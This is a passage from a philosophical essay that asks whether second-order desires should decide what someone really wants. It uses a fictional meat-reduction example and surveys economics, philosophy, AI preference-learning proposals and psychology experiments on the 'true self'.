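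Barnett contrasts revealed preferences with what people think is morally correct. If people reflected for long enough, they might conclude that hurting animals is wrong, and in that sense eating meat might be wrong according to "human values". But eating meat is generally acceptable by the standard of revealed preferences, and Barnett sees little pressure on people to reflect and change.

Barnett predicts this outcome but doesn't recommend it. Barnett calls these preferences "a mediocre value system" and doesn't particularly care to see AI maximise them, except insofar as Barnett's own friends, family and community would benefit. In an earlier entry, Barnett called factory farming "a giant net harm". The February entry is part of an argument that AI aligned to human shoppers might not be much morally better than AI that isn't.

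In Barnett's thread, a commenter called MichaelStJules objected that most people think eating meat is fine, so what they might conclude after long reflection isn't one of their current values. He added that people's other actions can express moral views that their shopping doesn't. After campaigns, companies have promised to use only cage-free eggs, even though few shoppers buy them. Someone who wants to infer people's values from their choices should therefore count votes, boycotts and donations as well as groceries.

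The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the cheapest way to make meat with fully mature technology would very likely involve no animal suffering. Someone who buys a burger today gets the taste and the treatment of the cow together. Her purchase shows that she prefers both to neither, but it is no evidence that she wants the cow to be treated that way.

Dana doesn't quite fit Barnett's contrast. Barnett compares what people buy with what they might think if they reflected, which most of them have never done. Dana reflected before January, so an AI system wouldn't need to guess what she would conclude.

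### Choosing a restaurant in the morning

Economists have their own reply to the claim that Dana simply prefers beef. People also choose which temptations to face, and those choices can reveal a conflict that the final order hides. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, begin with someone deciding on lunch. In the morning, when she isn't hungry, she prefers a vegetarian dish, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She may go to a vegetarian restaurant so that she can't order one. (Even there, they note, she may have to resist the dessert.)

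In standard theory this would be a strange thing to pay for. A standard chooser judges a menu by its best item, so adding a dish never makes a menu worse. Gul and Pesendorfer allow it to. They give each dish two scores. The first, u, is how highly she ranks the dish when it is the only thing she can have, and the second, v, is how tempting it is. The value of a menu is then:

**max(u + v) − max(v)**

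The first term is the highest combined score on the menu, and she orders the dish that has it. The second is the highest temptation score on the menu, whether or not she orders that dish. If she orders a less tempting dish, the difference between the two dishes' temptation scores is the cost of her self-control.

Suppose Dana's u is 5 for lentils and 3 for a burger, and her v is 0 for lentils and 4 for the burger. Then u + v is 5 for lentils and 7 for the burger.

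| Menu | What Dana orders | What the menu is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Lentils only | Lentils | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Burger only | Burger | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Both | Burger | 7 − 4 = 3 |

Dana would order the burger from the mixed menu, but she prefers the lentils-only menu. Resisting the burger wouldn't help her, because lentils eaten with a burger on the menu would be worth only 5 − 4 = 1. The mixed menu is worth exactly as much to her as a burgers-only menu, which is how Gul and Pesendorfer describe someone who succumbs to temptation.

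If the burger were less tempting, with a v of 1, its combined score would fall to 4 and Dana would order lentils from the mixed menu. That menu would be worth 5 − 1 = 4, which is better than burgers only but worse than lentils only. So she might walk an extra ten minutes for the lentils-only menu, even though she would order lentils from either one.

This is still revealed preference, since nobody has to ask Dana what she wants. At lunch she makes the same choice as a colleague who just likes burgers, but in the morning the colleague has no reason to walk past the burger place to get to one that serves only lentils.

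The model requires that when Dana prefers one menu to another, a menu combining the two ranks no higher than the first and no lower than the second. Gul and Pesendorfer admit that temptation needn't work this way. Temptations might add up, so that resisting the combined menu takes more effort than resisting either menu alone. Or her craving might be random, so that she gives in only half the time.

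Dana also has to expect the craving. If she is sure every morning that today she will have the lentils, she won't bother to avoid the burger place, and her bookings will look like those of someone with no conflict. People also avoid menus for reasons other than temptation. A man might prefer a steakhouse with no vegetarian dishes because ordering steak when there is a bean stew on the menu makes him feel guilty. By the model's definition, the bean stew is his temptation, though most people would say his conscience is bothering him.

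### What a year of receipts would show

An economist with a year of Dana's restaurant bookings and food receipts, along with the menus and prices, could learn a great deal. If she bought as much beef in January as in December, he would have some reason to doubt that her resolution was ever very strong. He could tell how cheap the beans had to be before she chose them, and whether she ate beef mainly at places that served nothing else. If she went out of her way to avoid burger places, he would have evidence of a conflict that her lunch orders alone would not show.

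He would have more trouble telling a lapse from a change of mind. If Dana eats almost no meat in January and eats beef regularly from March onwards, her receipts will look the same in either case.

Even if the economist knew that Dana chose the lentil restaurant to escape temptation, he couldn't conclude from this alone that the restaurant was good for her. In Robert Strotz's 1955 model, her preferences change between the morning and lunch. Taking the burger away pleases the morning Dana but disappoints the lunchtime one, so it is never a clear gain. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, her preferences stay the same and she is unambiguously better off without the burger. But the version of their model in which she can never resist temptation predicts exactly the same behaviour as Strotz's. The economist therefore can't tell from her bookings and orders which model is right, and he would need some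 other reason to side with the Dana who booked the table over the Dana who wanted the burger.

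## The view that second-order desires should decide

Harry Frankfurt's essay suggests a reason the economist lacked for siding with one of Dana's desires over the other, which is that Dana may have taken a side herself. If she wants a burger but also wants that desire not to determine what she eats, someone who defers to her only has to find out which desire she backs, not decide which is better.

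Amartya Sen and David George brought similar ideas into economics, and the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong used one in a proposal for how an AI should work out what people want. They disagree about how much a second-order desire should decide. Armstrong at first let it overrule every lower-order desire, but later gave that up.

### Taking sides among one's own desires

Frankfurt bases his argument on the difference between the unwilling addict and the wanton one. If desires differed only in strength, the two men would be alike, since the desire for the drug is the stronger one in both. But Frankfurt thinks that by forming a second-order volition, the unwilling addict identifies himself with the desire to stay off the drug, which makes it more truly his own, and withdraws from the craving. He can therefore sensibly describe the craving as an outside force, while the wanton addict can't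 because he hasn't identified himself with either desire.

Frankfurt explains free will in the same way. Sider notes in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that Frankfurt starts from freedom of action, which is roughly the freedom to do what one wants. Freedom of the will is the equivalent one level up, and depends on whether a person's will is "the will he wants to have", a phrase Norris (2010) quotes in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*.

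On Friday Dana did what she wanted to do, since nobody pushed the burger on her. But if she has a second-order volition in favour of her plan, she wanted to act on a different desire. On Frankfurt's view, her desire to keep to the plan is then more truly hers than the desire she acted on. Ordering the burger shows how strong her desire for burgers is, but a colleague would be wrong to conclude from it that she is a burger person at heart.

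This argument works only if Dana has the volition, and not just a wish to be rid of a nuisance. The desire she identifies with might also change. At the counter on Friday, after a long week, she could want the burger and be glad to want it, then identify with her plan again by Saturday lunchtime. Frankfurt's argument supports the desire she identifies with over the one she doesn't, but it doesn't determine which day's identification should count.

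Frankfurt also sets no standard for how people form these volitions, and he allows that they may do so capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. A man who wants to lose his taste for lentils because his brother-in-law laughed at them has a second-order volition, just as Dana does. So a second-order volition is not the same as reflective endorsement, which requires some thought.

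The fact that a desire is more truly Dana's doesn't by itself show that other people should go by it. Frankfurt was writing about what makes someone a person and what makes a will free, and he didn't offer a rule for helpers. A helper also needs the premise that helping Dana means helping her satisfy the desires she identifies with. That premise is plausible in many cases, but less so for a man who was brought up to be ashamed of enjoying food and wants to stop enjoying it.

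### Sen's rankings of rankings

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen complained that economists use one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what ought to be done, and her actual choices. Someone who had no use for these distinctions, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". He turned to second-order preferences because he thought this was too much for one ordering to represent.

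One of Sen's distinctions is between sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post about the essay, quotes his example. If knowing that other people are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. If Dana avoids pork because the thought of a pig farm would spoil her dinner, she does so partly for her own sake. But if she would enjoy the pork and refuses it because she objects to the farm, she is acting on a commitment and giving up a nicer meal. An economist who assumes that people choose whatever is best for them would therefore misunderstand her choice even when she refuses the pork.

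Sen proposed meta-rankings to make room for these distinctions. A person can rank a set of possible actions in many ways, and a meta-ranking is an ordering of those rankings. Sen suggested the idea at a conference in Bristol in 1972 and published it in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974).

Suppose Dana's options are beans, chicken and beef. Her actual choices might follow the ranking beef, chicken, beans. She would most like to have the ranking beans, chicken, beef, but she would also be fairly pleased with chicken, beans, beef. A meta-ranking, which orders the rankings themselves, can record all of this. That is useful for someone who wants to eat less meat without giving it up, because her ideal ranking alone wouldn't show that moving from beef to chicken was progress by her own standards.

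Sen's examples include Dana's kind of wish. He says that a meta-ranking can express which preferences someone would have preferred to have, and he illustrates this first with "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more" and then with a wish to enjoy smoking less. He also describes a heroin user who is better off with heroin given his current tastes, but would rather not have those tastes.

Sen presents meta-rankings as a general technique and stresses that a structure is not a theory. He doesn't claim that the higher ranking should always win. People can rank rankings by how moral they are, by a political ideology or by the interests of a class, so Dana could have several meta-rankings that disagree. She might put the ranking with beans first at the top when judging by what is good for animals, but choose the one with beef first when judging by which tastes would make family dinners easiest, because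 her relatives cook a lot of beef. Telling an AI to follow her higher-order preferences would not settle which meta-ranking it should use.

*Amartya Sen's commitments* goes further than Sen does here. It suggests that someone who wishes he liked vegetarian food more may choose the vegetarian dish because of that wish, since he prefers the arrangement in which he chooses it. People may well do this, but the wish alone is a poor reason to. If Dana wishes she liked lentils and orders them while disliking them, she still doesn't like lentils and doesn't enjoy her lunch. Her wish is a reason to try to change her taste, such as by learning to cook lentils well. It counts against ordering a burger in the meantime only if she also has something else, such as a judgment about farms or a volition that her plan should win.

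Sen acknowledged that economists can't apply his scheme just by watching what people choose, because this reveals at most the ranking behind their choices. Evidence about commitment, he wrote, "cannot be sought in the mere observation of actual choices", and has to come partly from introspection and discussion.

### George's test for better and worse tastes

David George, an economist at La Salle University, asked when a change in someone's tastes leaves her better off. Economists usually judge an outcome by the preferences a person already has, but if those preferences change too, they have two sets to judge by. Suppose Dana comes to prefer beans to beef over the course of a year. A dinner of beans at the end of the year is a treat by her new tastes but a disappointment by her old ones.

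George answers by asking which taste Dana would rather have. If she wants to prefer beans, the change makes her better off. If advertising makes her crave burgers more, she is worse off, even though she can buy exactly what she now wants.

George (1984), in *Meta‐Preferences*, kept the economist's definition, by which a person prefers one thing to another if she would choose it when offered both. So George and the economist can agree that Dana's order on Friday reveals a preference for the burger. George adds that she may prefer not to have this preference, in which case he calls it an unpreferred preference.

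George developed this view partly as an alternative to models that split a person into two selves, such as a morning Dana and a lunchtime Dana. He argues in *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences* (George, 1998) that a two-selves model supports restricting the later self only if she is clearly less able to act rationally. That might be true of someone who is drunk, but a hungry woman comparing burgers is usually quite rational, so the model gives no reason to favour the self who made the plan. George instead treats Dana as one person with a preference about her preferences, so a change of taste can be a gain or a loss for her as a whole.

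George arrived at the idea largely by introspection. In *Moving from the Empirically Testable to the Merely Plausible* (2014), he recalls that he freely chose to do things he would, at some level, rather not have done, and that he sometimes felt better off with fewer choices. He reasoned that taking an option away can change what a person wants, because people often stop thinking about things they no longer see. In the 1998 paper, he argued that ruling out some future choices leaves a person better off if it changes her preferences in a way she prefers.

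In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a restaurant that serves only lentils helps Dana without changing her rankings. George's argument applies only if her preference changes. If she spends lunch there thinking about burgers, the visit hasn't given her the taste she wanted, and his argument doesn't show that it helped her.

George also blamed markets for many unwanted tastes. *Unpreferred Preferences* (George 2001) points out that people have no recognised property rights in their own preferences. A burger chain has to compensate Dana if it damages her car, but not if it gives her a craving she didn't want. George concludes that, by people's own judgment, markets change their preferences for the worse too often and for the better too seldom. His book *Preference Pollution*, published the same year, extends the complaint to gambling, credit and entertainment.

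This is a good reason to distrust cravings, but companies can create second-order preferences too. A diet company profits if Dana wishes she never wanted a burger, and it may have worked hard to give her that wish. By George's test, losing the craving would make her better off, wherever the wish came from.

Later work applies similar ideas more directly to choices. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that economists need to allow for mistakes and also separate the preferences people identify with from those they don't. Dana knew what was in the burger, so an economist who looked only for mistakes would find nothing to correct. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, proposes deferring to "confirmed choices", meaning choices that people, when their welfare is being assessed, want themselves to repeat. If Dana says on Saturday that she would want herself to order the burger again,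 her order counts as good evidence. This works well for one of the innocent explanations of Friday, that her plan always allowed for the occasional burger with colleagues. In that case she can confirm the order while still wishing that she craved burgers less.

### Armstrong's proposal for AI

Armstrong wanted to fix a gap in how AI systems might learn what people want. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, one of the best-known approaches, an AI learns a person's goals on the assumption that the person knows them and is trying to achieve them. But many people don't fit this assumption. Armstrong's examples in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a post he had published by September 2016, include people who procrastinate and people who are prejudiced but don't want to be. When what someone says conflicts with what she does, the AI could reasonably take either as showing her true preferences,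 and the approach gives no rule for choosing between them.

His proposal was to build people's preferences about their preferences into the AI's model. For Dana it would work roughly as follows.

1. The AI takes evidence that it can't influence, such as what Dana did over the past year, and works out her revealed preferences. She ate a lot of beef.
2. It looks for meta-preferences of two kinds. One kind concerns "unendorsed factors", which affect her decisions although she doesn't want them to. Her craving might be one. The other kind concerns properties she wants her decisions to have but which they lack, such as consistency between January and March.
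3. It uses these to work out a bias term, which corrects the revealed preferences. Something counts as a bias only if Dana endorses calling it one, at some level.
4. The corrected preferences are what the AI takes her to want. If she regards her craving as a bias, it infers that she wanted the beans on Friday.

The third step protects people from an AI that would impose its own opinions. If Dana's colleague loves burgers and has no wish to change, the AI would find no bias in him to correct, even if it had excellent arguments against eating meat. The same is probably true of Holton's cheerful carnivore, who accepts the arguments but doesn't seem to want his decisions to follow them. Armstrong's rule gives weight to how people want to decide, which may differ from what they judge they ought to do.

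Armstrong saw that a meta-preference can go too far. He writes that wanting to procrastinate less is good, but not if it reduces imagination too much. He thought it would make sense to weigh the two levels against each other but couldn't see clearly how to do it, so he assumed that higher-order preferences take precedence over all lower ones. He guarded against excess by going up another level, where a third-order preference for imagination could overrule part of the second-order preference against procrastinating.

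He illustrates the third level with cake. Many people think that their choice between two things shouldn't depend on a third thing they turn down. But a polite guest may take the second-largest slice to avoid looking greedy. If the host removes the largest slice, the guest moves down to a smaller one, so his choice has changed because of a slice he never took. The guest can reasonably keep his manners and make an exception to the principle, which requires a preference about his meta-preference. Dana might make a similar exception for her grandmother's stew. She wants her plan to govern her meals, but she doesn't want that wish to make her refuse food that someone spent all day cooking. In that case, the AI should infer that she wants beans on Friday and stew on Sunday.

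Strict precedence has an odd result when the higher-order desire is faint. Suppose Dana adores cheese and once or twice a year thinks vaguely that it would be nice not to. If she would call her love of cheese a bias because of that thought, the AI has to act on the thought. Armstrong gave higher-order desires precedence because he lacked a way of weighing them, and he never argued that they should have this much influence.

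By the time he published a longer research agenda in 2019, Armstrong had dropped the rule. He no longer started from revealed preferences, because he had come to think that behaviour alone can't establish what someone prefers. Instead, he looked for preferences in people's mental models of situations, such as the thought that an evening would be nicer with a burger. Each preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels it, and the AI settles most conflicts by adding up the weighted preferences. Meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about. Armstrong says that a weakly held meta-preference need not overrule a strongly held preference, such as a strong love for a particular person.

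Suppose Dana's desire for a burger has a weight of 6 and her desire to keep to her plan has a weight of 4. Suppose also that a strong wish not to be moved by burgers halves the weight of the first desire, while a faint one cuts it by a tenth. The strong wish lowers that weight to 3, which is less than the weight of her desire to keep to her plan, but the faint wish lowers it only to 5.4, which is still more.

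| Dana's higher-order desires | What the AI infers under strict precedence | What it infers with weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | Burger | Burger (6 against 4) |
| A strong wish not to be moved by burgers | Beans | Beans (3 against 4) |
| A faint wish not to be moved by burgers | Beans | Burger (5.4 against 4) |
| The strong wish, and a third-order wish to stop policing her appetite that undoes half its effect | Burger | Burger (4.5 against 4) |

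The weighted version seems clearly better, since it lets the AI distinguish a woman who badly wants to change from one who has an occasional regret. But it no longer supports the simple view that second-order desires should decide. The result now depends on the weights, and somebody has to decide how much a strong wish reduces the weight given to a craving. Armstrong leaves part of this to the person. He notes that philosophers might want their higher-order preferences to count for more, and he would let such a wish change how the AI combines their other preferences. Whether Dana's second-order desires should outrank her appetite would then depend partly on whether she thinks they should, if she has ever considered it.

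Armstrong also allowed an exception for terrible meta-preferences. When a critic objected that many people have them, he replied that in those cases he would give more weight to the person's first-order preferences. That is probably sensible, but it means that someone other than Dana may be judging whether her meta-preferences are good enough to follow.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, had already made a much more ambitious proposal in 2004. He suggested that a powerful AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. His definition also includes a second-order desire, in the condition that we "were more the people we wished we were". Dana wishes she were someone whom burgers didn't tempt, so this condition favours the beans. The other conditions might not, because if she knew more, she might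 learn that her eating less meat does less good than she supposed, and stop wishing to change. The proposal also concerns what people would want together, so it might not apply to one woman's dinner.

Armstrong's 2019 proposal relies more on Dana's current preferences. He doubts that preferences formed in such unusual circumstances are good evidence of what someone wants now, and counts them only if the person wishes her own preferences were closer to them. He would use her answers to short, ordinary hypothetical questions, although an AI can influence those answers by how it asks.

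### Why stop at the second order?

If Dana's desire about her desires has authority over them, then a desire about that desire should have authority over it. Dana might want not to want burgers, but also be tired of being someone who frets about her appetite. She could then wonder whether she ought to be tired of it. There may be no highest desire, in which case the rule that the highest desire always wins gives no answer.

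Frankfurt accepts that the series has no theoretical limit, but he thinks common sense, and perhaps "a saving fatigue", keeps most people from forming desires of ever higher orders. His more serious reply is that when a person identifies herself decisively with one of her first-order desires, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If Dana has made up her mind to back the plan, asking whether she wants to want to back it adds nothing. Frankfurt doesn't mind whether we say that her commitment implies an endless series of approving desires or that it leaves no point in asking about them.

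Norris finds this makeshift. He thinks Frankfurt has to choose between an endless series of desires and a commitment that simply ends it, and that the second option has its own problems. If a commitment controls a person so completely that all her higher desires agree with it, it is unclear how much freedom she has left. Norris also thinks Frankfurt doesn't explain what makes such a commitment rightfully binding. The worry about freedom matters less for someone who only wants to know which desire Dana sides with, since she can side with one without having been free to choose the other. The lack of an explanation for why the commitment is binding matters more, because people also commit decisively to foolish diets.

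Armstrong first replied by allowing preferences only up to the fourth order, because he thought a longer series might never settle on an answer. This would rarely matter in practice, since few people have fourth-order preferences about what they eat. But under strict precedence, a person who did form one could use it to overrule everything else she wanted. The weighted version reduces this problem because a weak fourth-order preference makes only a small difference. It still requires each meta-preference to refer only to preferences below it, and Armstrong admits that self-referential preferences remain a problem. A common example is that many people would reject a machine's answer about what they really want just because a machine had imposed it.

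George's welfare test compares the taste Dana has with the taste she would rather have, but leaves out whether she approves of that preference. A defender could say this is enough for most purposes, because people often wish they liked burgers less but fairly rarely regret that wish. Someone recovering from years of strict dieting might regret it, however, and her third-order desire may matter more than her second-order one.

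The regress is a smaller problem for Sen than for the others, because he doesn't need the top ranking to decide. He also found a use for the higher orders. Dana can say which of several rankings come closest to her real welfare, much as a witness helps the police build up a picture of a face. Her answers can show how much better one meal is for her than another. Asking about still higher rankings makes the estimate more precise, and an economist can stop once it is precise enough.

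Frankfurt's reply probably stops the series for Dana, if she has made up her mind. But then her decision is what stops it, and she could decide on the beans without having any desire about her desires. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are themselves only desires, and it is hard to see why one of them should settle the matter just because it is about another desire.

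## The view that neither kind of desire outranks the other

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objects to Frankfurt that someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires. If two of Dana's second-order desires conflict, she may not care which wins. Watson concludes that adding second-order volitions to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". He thinks Frankfurt's decisive commitment is arbitrary if it just means refusing to go up another level of desire.

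Watson also thinks Frankfurt describes decisions in the wrong order. People usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to be moved by. They sometimes choose an action they had no desire for until then. Once Dana judges that the beans are better, her reasons for ordering them are also reasons to want to act on her desire for the beans. So she may well have a second-order volition, but it follows from her judgment and gives that desire no extra authority.

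### Valuing and wanting

Watson replaces Frankfurt's levels with a distinction between valuing something and merely wanting it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees no value at all in injuring his opponent, not even a small value that other things outweigh. More often, a person does value what she wants, but wants it more strongly than she values it. Dana is probably like this, since she thinks the taste of a burger is worth something.

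For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as "definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". Together with her factual beliefs, they produce her judgments about what to do, all things considered, but something else may move her to act. Watson also holds that if a supposed value never inclined someone to act, even when the occasion arose, we would have reason to doubt that she held it. So an economist with a year of Dana's receipts could still find evidence against her account of herself.

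Watson thinks people value eating partly because they get hungry and enjoy food, and most would think they had lost something if they lived on tasteless capsules. So Dana can value both enjoying a burger and eating less meat. Watson also thinks that some scruples aren't values. Someone who learned as a child that divorce is wicked may still feel guilty about leaving a marriage he sees no reason to continue, and Watson thinks this aversion is no more a value than hunger is. The same could be true of a man who feels that dinner without meat isn't a proper dinner, or of a woman who feels ashamed of eating meat, if neither would defend the feeling.

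So Watson still ranks some of Dana's motives above others. He gives authority to her considered values, which may well favour the beans, rather than to her second-order desires. But he admits that a person's values can conflict in ways she can't resolve. Like Holton, he notices that temptation can shift a person's judgment while it lasts, and he thinks this makes it harder to say what her values are.

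### Wholeheartedness

Frankfurt's later work puts less emphasis on levels of desire. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, explains that Frankfurt came to ask whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her higher-order attitudes rather than others. In his 1987 essay "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt compares this with checking a sum. A person could go on checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary if she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. In the same way, Dana is wholehearted about her plan if she backs it without reservation and sees no need to reopen the question, even if she still craves burgers.

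This is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness. However, Dana's wish now has authority because she is undivided about it, and a wish about burgers, rather than about her desires, could have authority for the same reason. The reply also helps less with people who are not wholehearted, who probably include many of those who want to eat less meat. If Dana half wants to be someone who doesn't care about burgers and half suspects that such people are dull, she has no wholehearted attitude for anyone to follow.

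Scanlon points out that Frankfurt's interest moved over the years from moral responsibility to something like psychological health. It may well be good for Dana to be wholehearted, but this doesn't show that a wholehearted wish is wise, since people can also be wholehearted about a feud.

Scanlon also doubts that rejecting an attitude makes it any less one's own. He imagines a husband who firmly believes that his wife's feelings are important, but they never come to mind on their own when he makes plans. He knows this, so he always stops to check. His wife might appreciate the effort and still reasonably wish that he didn't need to make it. She would be right to think that his thoughtlessness was part of him, even though he disapproved of it and kept it under control. By the same reasoning, Dana's liking for burgers is part of her, and a description of her that left it out would be inaccurate.

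### Huckleberry Finn and the reluctant hunter

Sometimes the desire a person rejects is the better one. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. His conscience troubles him, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he can't bring himself to give Jim up and says the man is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

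Huck is akratic in the strict sense, since he still thinks he ought to turn Jim in. In "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that Huck's sympathy was better than his morality, and that people should let their sympathies put pressure on their principles. He didn't think people should always act on sympathy. A mother, for example, is right to hand her terrified child to a doctor despite her sympathy for the child.

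Bennett treats Huck's sympathy as a feeling and puts all the arguments on the other side. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), gives Huck more credit. While they travel together, Huck listens to Jim's hopes and worries and comes to see him as a person much like himself. He never turns this into an argument against slavery, but it is why he can't betray Jim. Arpaly thinks Huck responds to good moral reasons without knowing they are good, and deserves praise for it. If she is right, acting against one's judgment can show more understanding than the judgment does.

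Meat provides a similar case. Ray, also invented, comes from a family of deer hunters and admires their patience and knowledge of the woods. But every November he gets a deer in his sights, feels sorry for it and lowers the rifle. He is ashamed of this and wishes that pity didn't move him.

Ray's desires have the same structure as Dana's. He wants to spare the deer and also wants to shoot it, and he has a second-order volition to act on the desire to shoot. If what a person really wants is always settled by second-order desires, an AI should infer that Ray really wanted to shoot, and should help him lose his pity. It might suggest that he start by butchering deer that his brothers have shot, or watch hunting videos until they stop upsetting him.

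Some supporters of the rule would accept this. People often want help losing a feeling, and few would object when a medical student asks how to stop fainting at the sight of blood. Ray is an adult who has thought about hunting. An AI that refused to help him would be replacing his opinion of hunting with its own.

Supporters who don't accept it could say that Ray's wish came from his family and isn't really his own. But his pity may have come from outside him too, perhaps from picture books. If he would still defend hunting in a calm moment, hunting is among his values even by Watson's test. Armstrong's exception for terrible meta-preferences helps them only if someone other than Ray decides that his is terrible.

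They could also say that Ray does want to lose his pity, but that an AI should consider the deer as well. This position is coherent and keeps the rule as an account of what Ray wants. However, it suggests that someone who is keen for an AI to back Dana's wish to eat less meat may be thinking more about cows than about the order of her desires.

### Experiments on the true self

Psychologists have found that people reason in roughly this way about which desires belong to someone's "true self", the person he is deep down. For *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2014), Newman, De Freitas and Knobe gave 54 undergraduates one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels and acts on a pull towards discrimination. In the other, loosely based on Huck, he believes in advancing his own race but sometimes feels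 and acts on a pull towards equality. In both stories he wishes he could stop feeling the pull. If people used second-order desires to decide which desires are really Jim's, the students should have said in both cases that the pull was not part of his true self.

The students rated four statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), so lower numbers mean more agreement.

| Statement about Jim | Pull towards equality | Pull towards discrimination |
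|---|---|---|
| He actually values it, despite his conscious beliefs | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him towards it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him towards it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him towards it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

The students understood both stories in much the same way, since their ratings of Jim's feelings and beliefs hardly differed. But they were more willing to attribute the pull to his true self, and to call it one of his values, when it was towards equality. On a scale with a midpoint of 5, the students on average leaned only mildly towards saying that Jim's true self favoured equality.

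People who disagree about what is good also disagree about what belongs to a person's true self. Newman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some participants read about a man who felt distaste for gay people but believed on reflection that homosexuality was acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but believed on reflection that doing so was wrong. Liberals tended to see the accepting belief as part of the man's true self but not the disapproving one, and conservatives tended to do the opposite.

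In 2025, Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two other experiments from that earlier work with a much larger sample of 803 Americans, who read about people whose behaviour had changed. Participants again thought that changes for the better reflected the true self more than changes for the worse. The effect was smaller than before. On one measure, the direction of the change accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers, after setting aside other measured influences, compared with 39% in the original. But the effect of politics was much larger, at 35% compared with 4%. Liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in changes that fitted their own views.

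The same bias affects what people call weakness of will. Newman and colleagues gave 139 adults stories about an assassin or a robber who decides what would be best and then does the opposite. The adults rated how strongly they agreed that he showed weakness of will, on a nine-point scale where 9 was the strongest agreement. The average was 5.73 when he had decided to quit but carried on, and 2.74 when he had decided to carry on but quit.

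Knobe's blog post *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024) applies these findings to philosophers' favourite example, the heroin addict who wishes she didn't crave the drug. Most people think that her craving isn't part of her true self. Knobe asks readers to imagine a woman who feels a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she didn't, because her friends all use it. Few people would say that her aversion isn't part of her true self. So he thinks the original example persuades people because heroin is bad, and that the addict's rejection of her craving has little to do with it.

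Knobe suggests a case that removes this influence. A student longs to study one subject but thinks on reflection that she ought to study another, and the reader has no opinion about which is better. Knobe reports that in such cases most people assign the unreflective longing to her true self. If that is right, reflection counts against seeing a desire as part of someone's true self when the reader has no opinion about which choice is better.

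None of these experiments was about meat, and they measured what people believe, so a philosopher could reply that the participants were mistaken and the true self is the reflective one. But the findings should worry anyone who finds it obvious that the real Dana is the one who wants to cut down. A reader who thinks people should eat less meat would probably find this obvious whether or not it was true. A cattle farmer might find it just as obvious that the real Dana is the one enjoying her burger, and that she has picked up some silly ideas from her friends. Readers can check whether their own values are shaping their judgment by asking whether it is equally obvious that the real Ray is the one who wants to shoot.

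### Counting every desire

Someone could ask what would be good for Dana instead of trying to find the real Dana. Many philosophers think a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and some of them count only her second-order desires. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, counts both first-order and second-order desires, including moral and selfish ones.

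Heathwood's case for this is largely indirect. Philosophers usually leave out some kinds of desire because counting them all seems to give the wrong answer in some examples. Heathwood argues that a different distinction, between two senses of wanting, deals with four of these problems. In one sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so they want to do anything they do voluntarily. In the other, they want only what genuinely attracts them. Heathwood counts every desire of the second kind, whatever it is about, and none that are merely of the first.

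One of Heathwood's examples is a smoker who quits and spends a month craving cigarettes. At every moment he does what he most wants in the first sense, which is not to smoke. A theory that counted this desire would imply that he had a good month, but he would call it awful. Heathwood's theory implies that the month was bad, because cigarettes attracted him throughout and not smoking held no appeal.

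Dana's month without burgers could be bad for her in the same way, even if it led to something better. Her wish to be rid of the craving counts too, but only as far as the prospect attracts her. Becoming someone who cooks lentils and never thinks about beef adds to her welfare if she is excited about it, but not if she just thinks coolly that it would be for the best. Guilt also counts, because Heathwood thinks that feeling guilty about an act involves really wanting not to have done it. If Dana feels guilty about a burger all weekend, eating it may have been worse for her than eating the beans.

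On this view, a second-order desire cannot by itself override a first-order one. Heathwood considers an addict who enjoys his drug, has an endless supply and suffers no side effects. Heathwood thinks the drug benefits this man, even if the man wishes he weren't addicted. By George's test, the addiction would probably count as a loss.

Heathwood is writing about what is good for a person, which may not be what she is trying to achieve. In another of his examples, you let a friend have the last slice of pizza although you badly want it. You are worse off, but you would do it again. Dana's reasons for eating less meat concern farms and the climate, so she could agree that the burger would be better for her and still want help ordering the beans. An AI that considered only her welfare, as Heathwood understands it, might keep recommending the burger.

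### Preferences without mistakes

Economists have tried to avoid choosing between Dana's desires by asking what she would prefer if she made no mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this approach preference purification, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) examine it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. In a well-known version, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, say that people often make choices they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. On their view, an economist should work out what people would have chosen under those conditions and measure their welfare by that.

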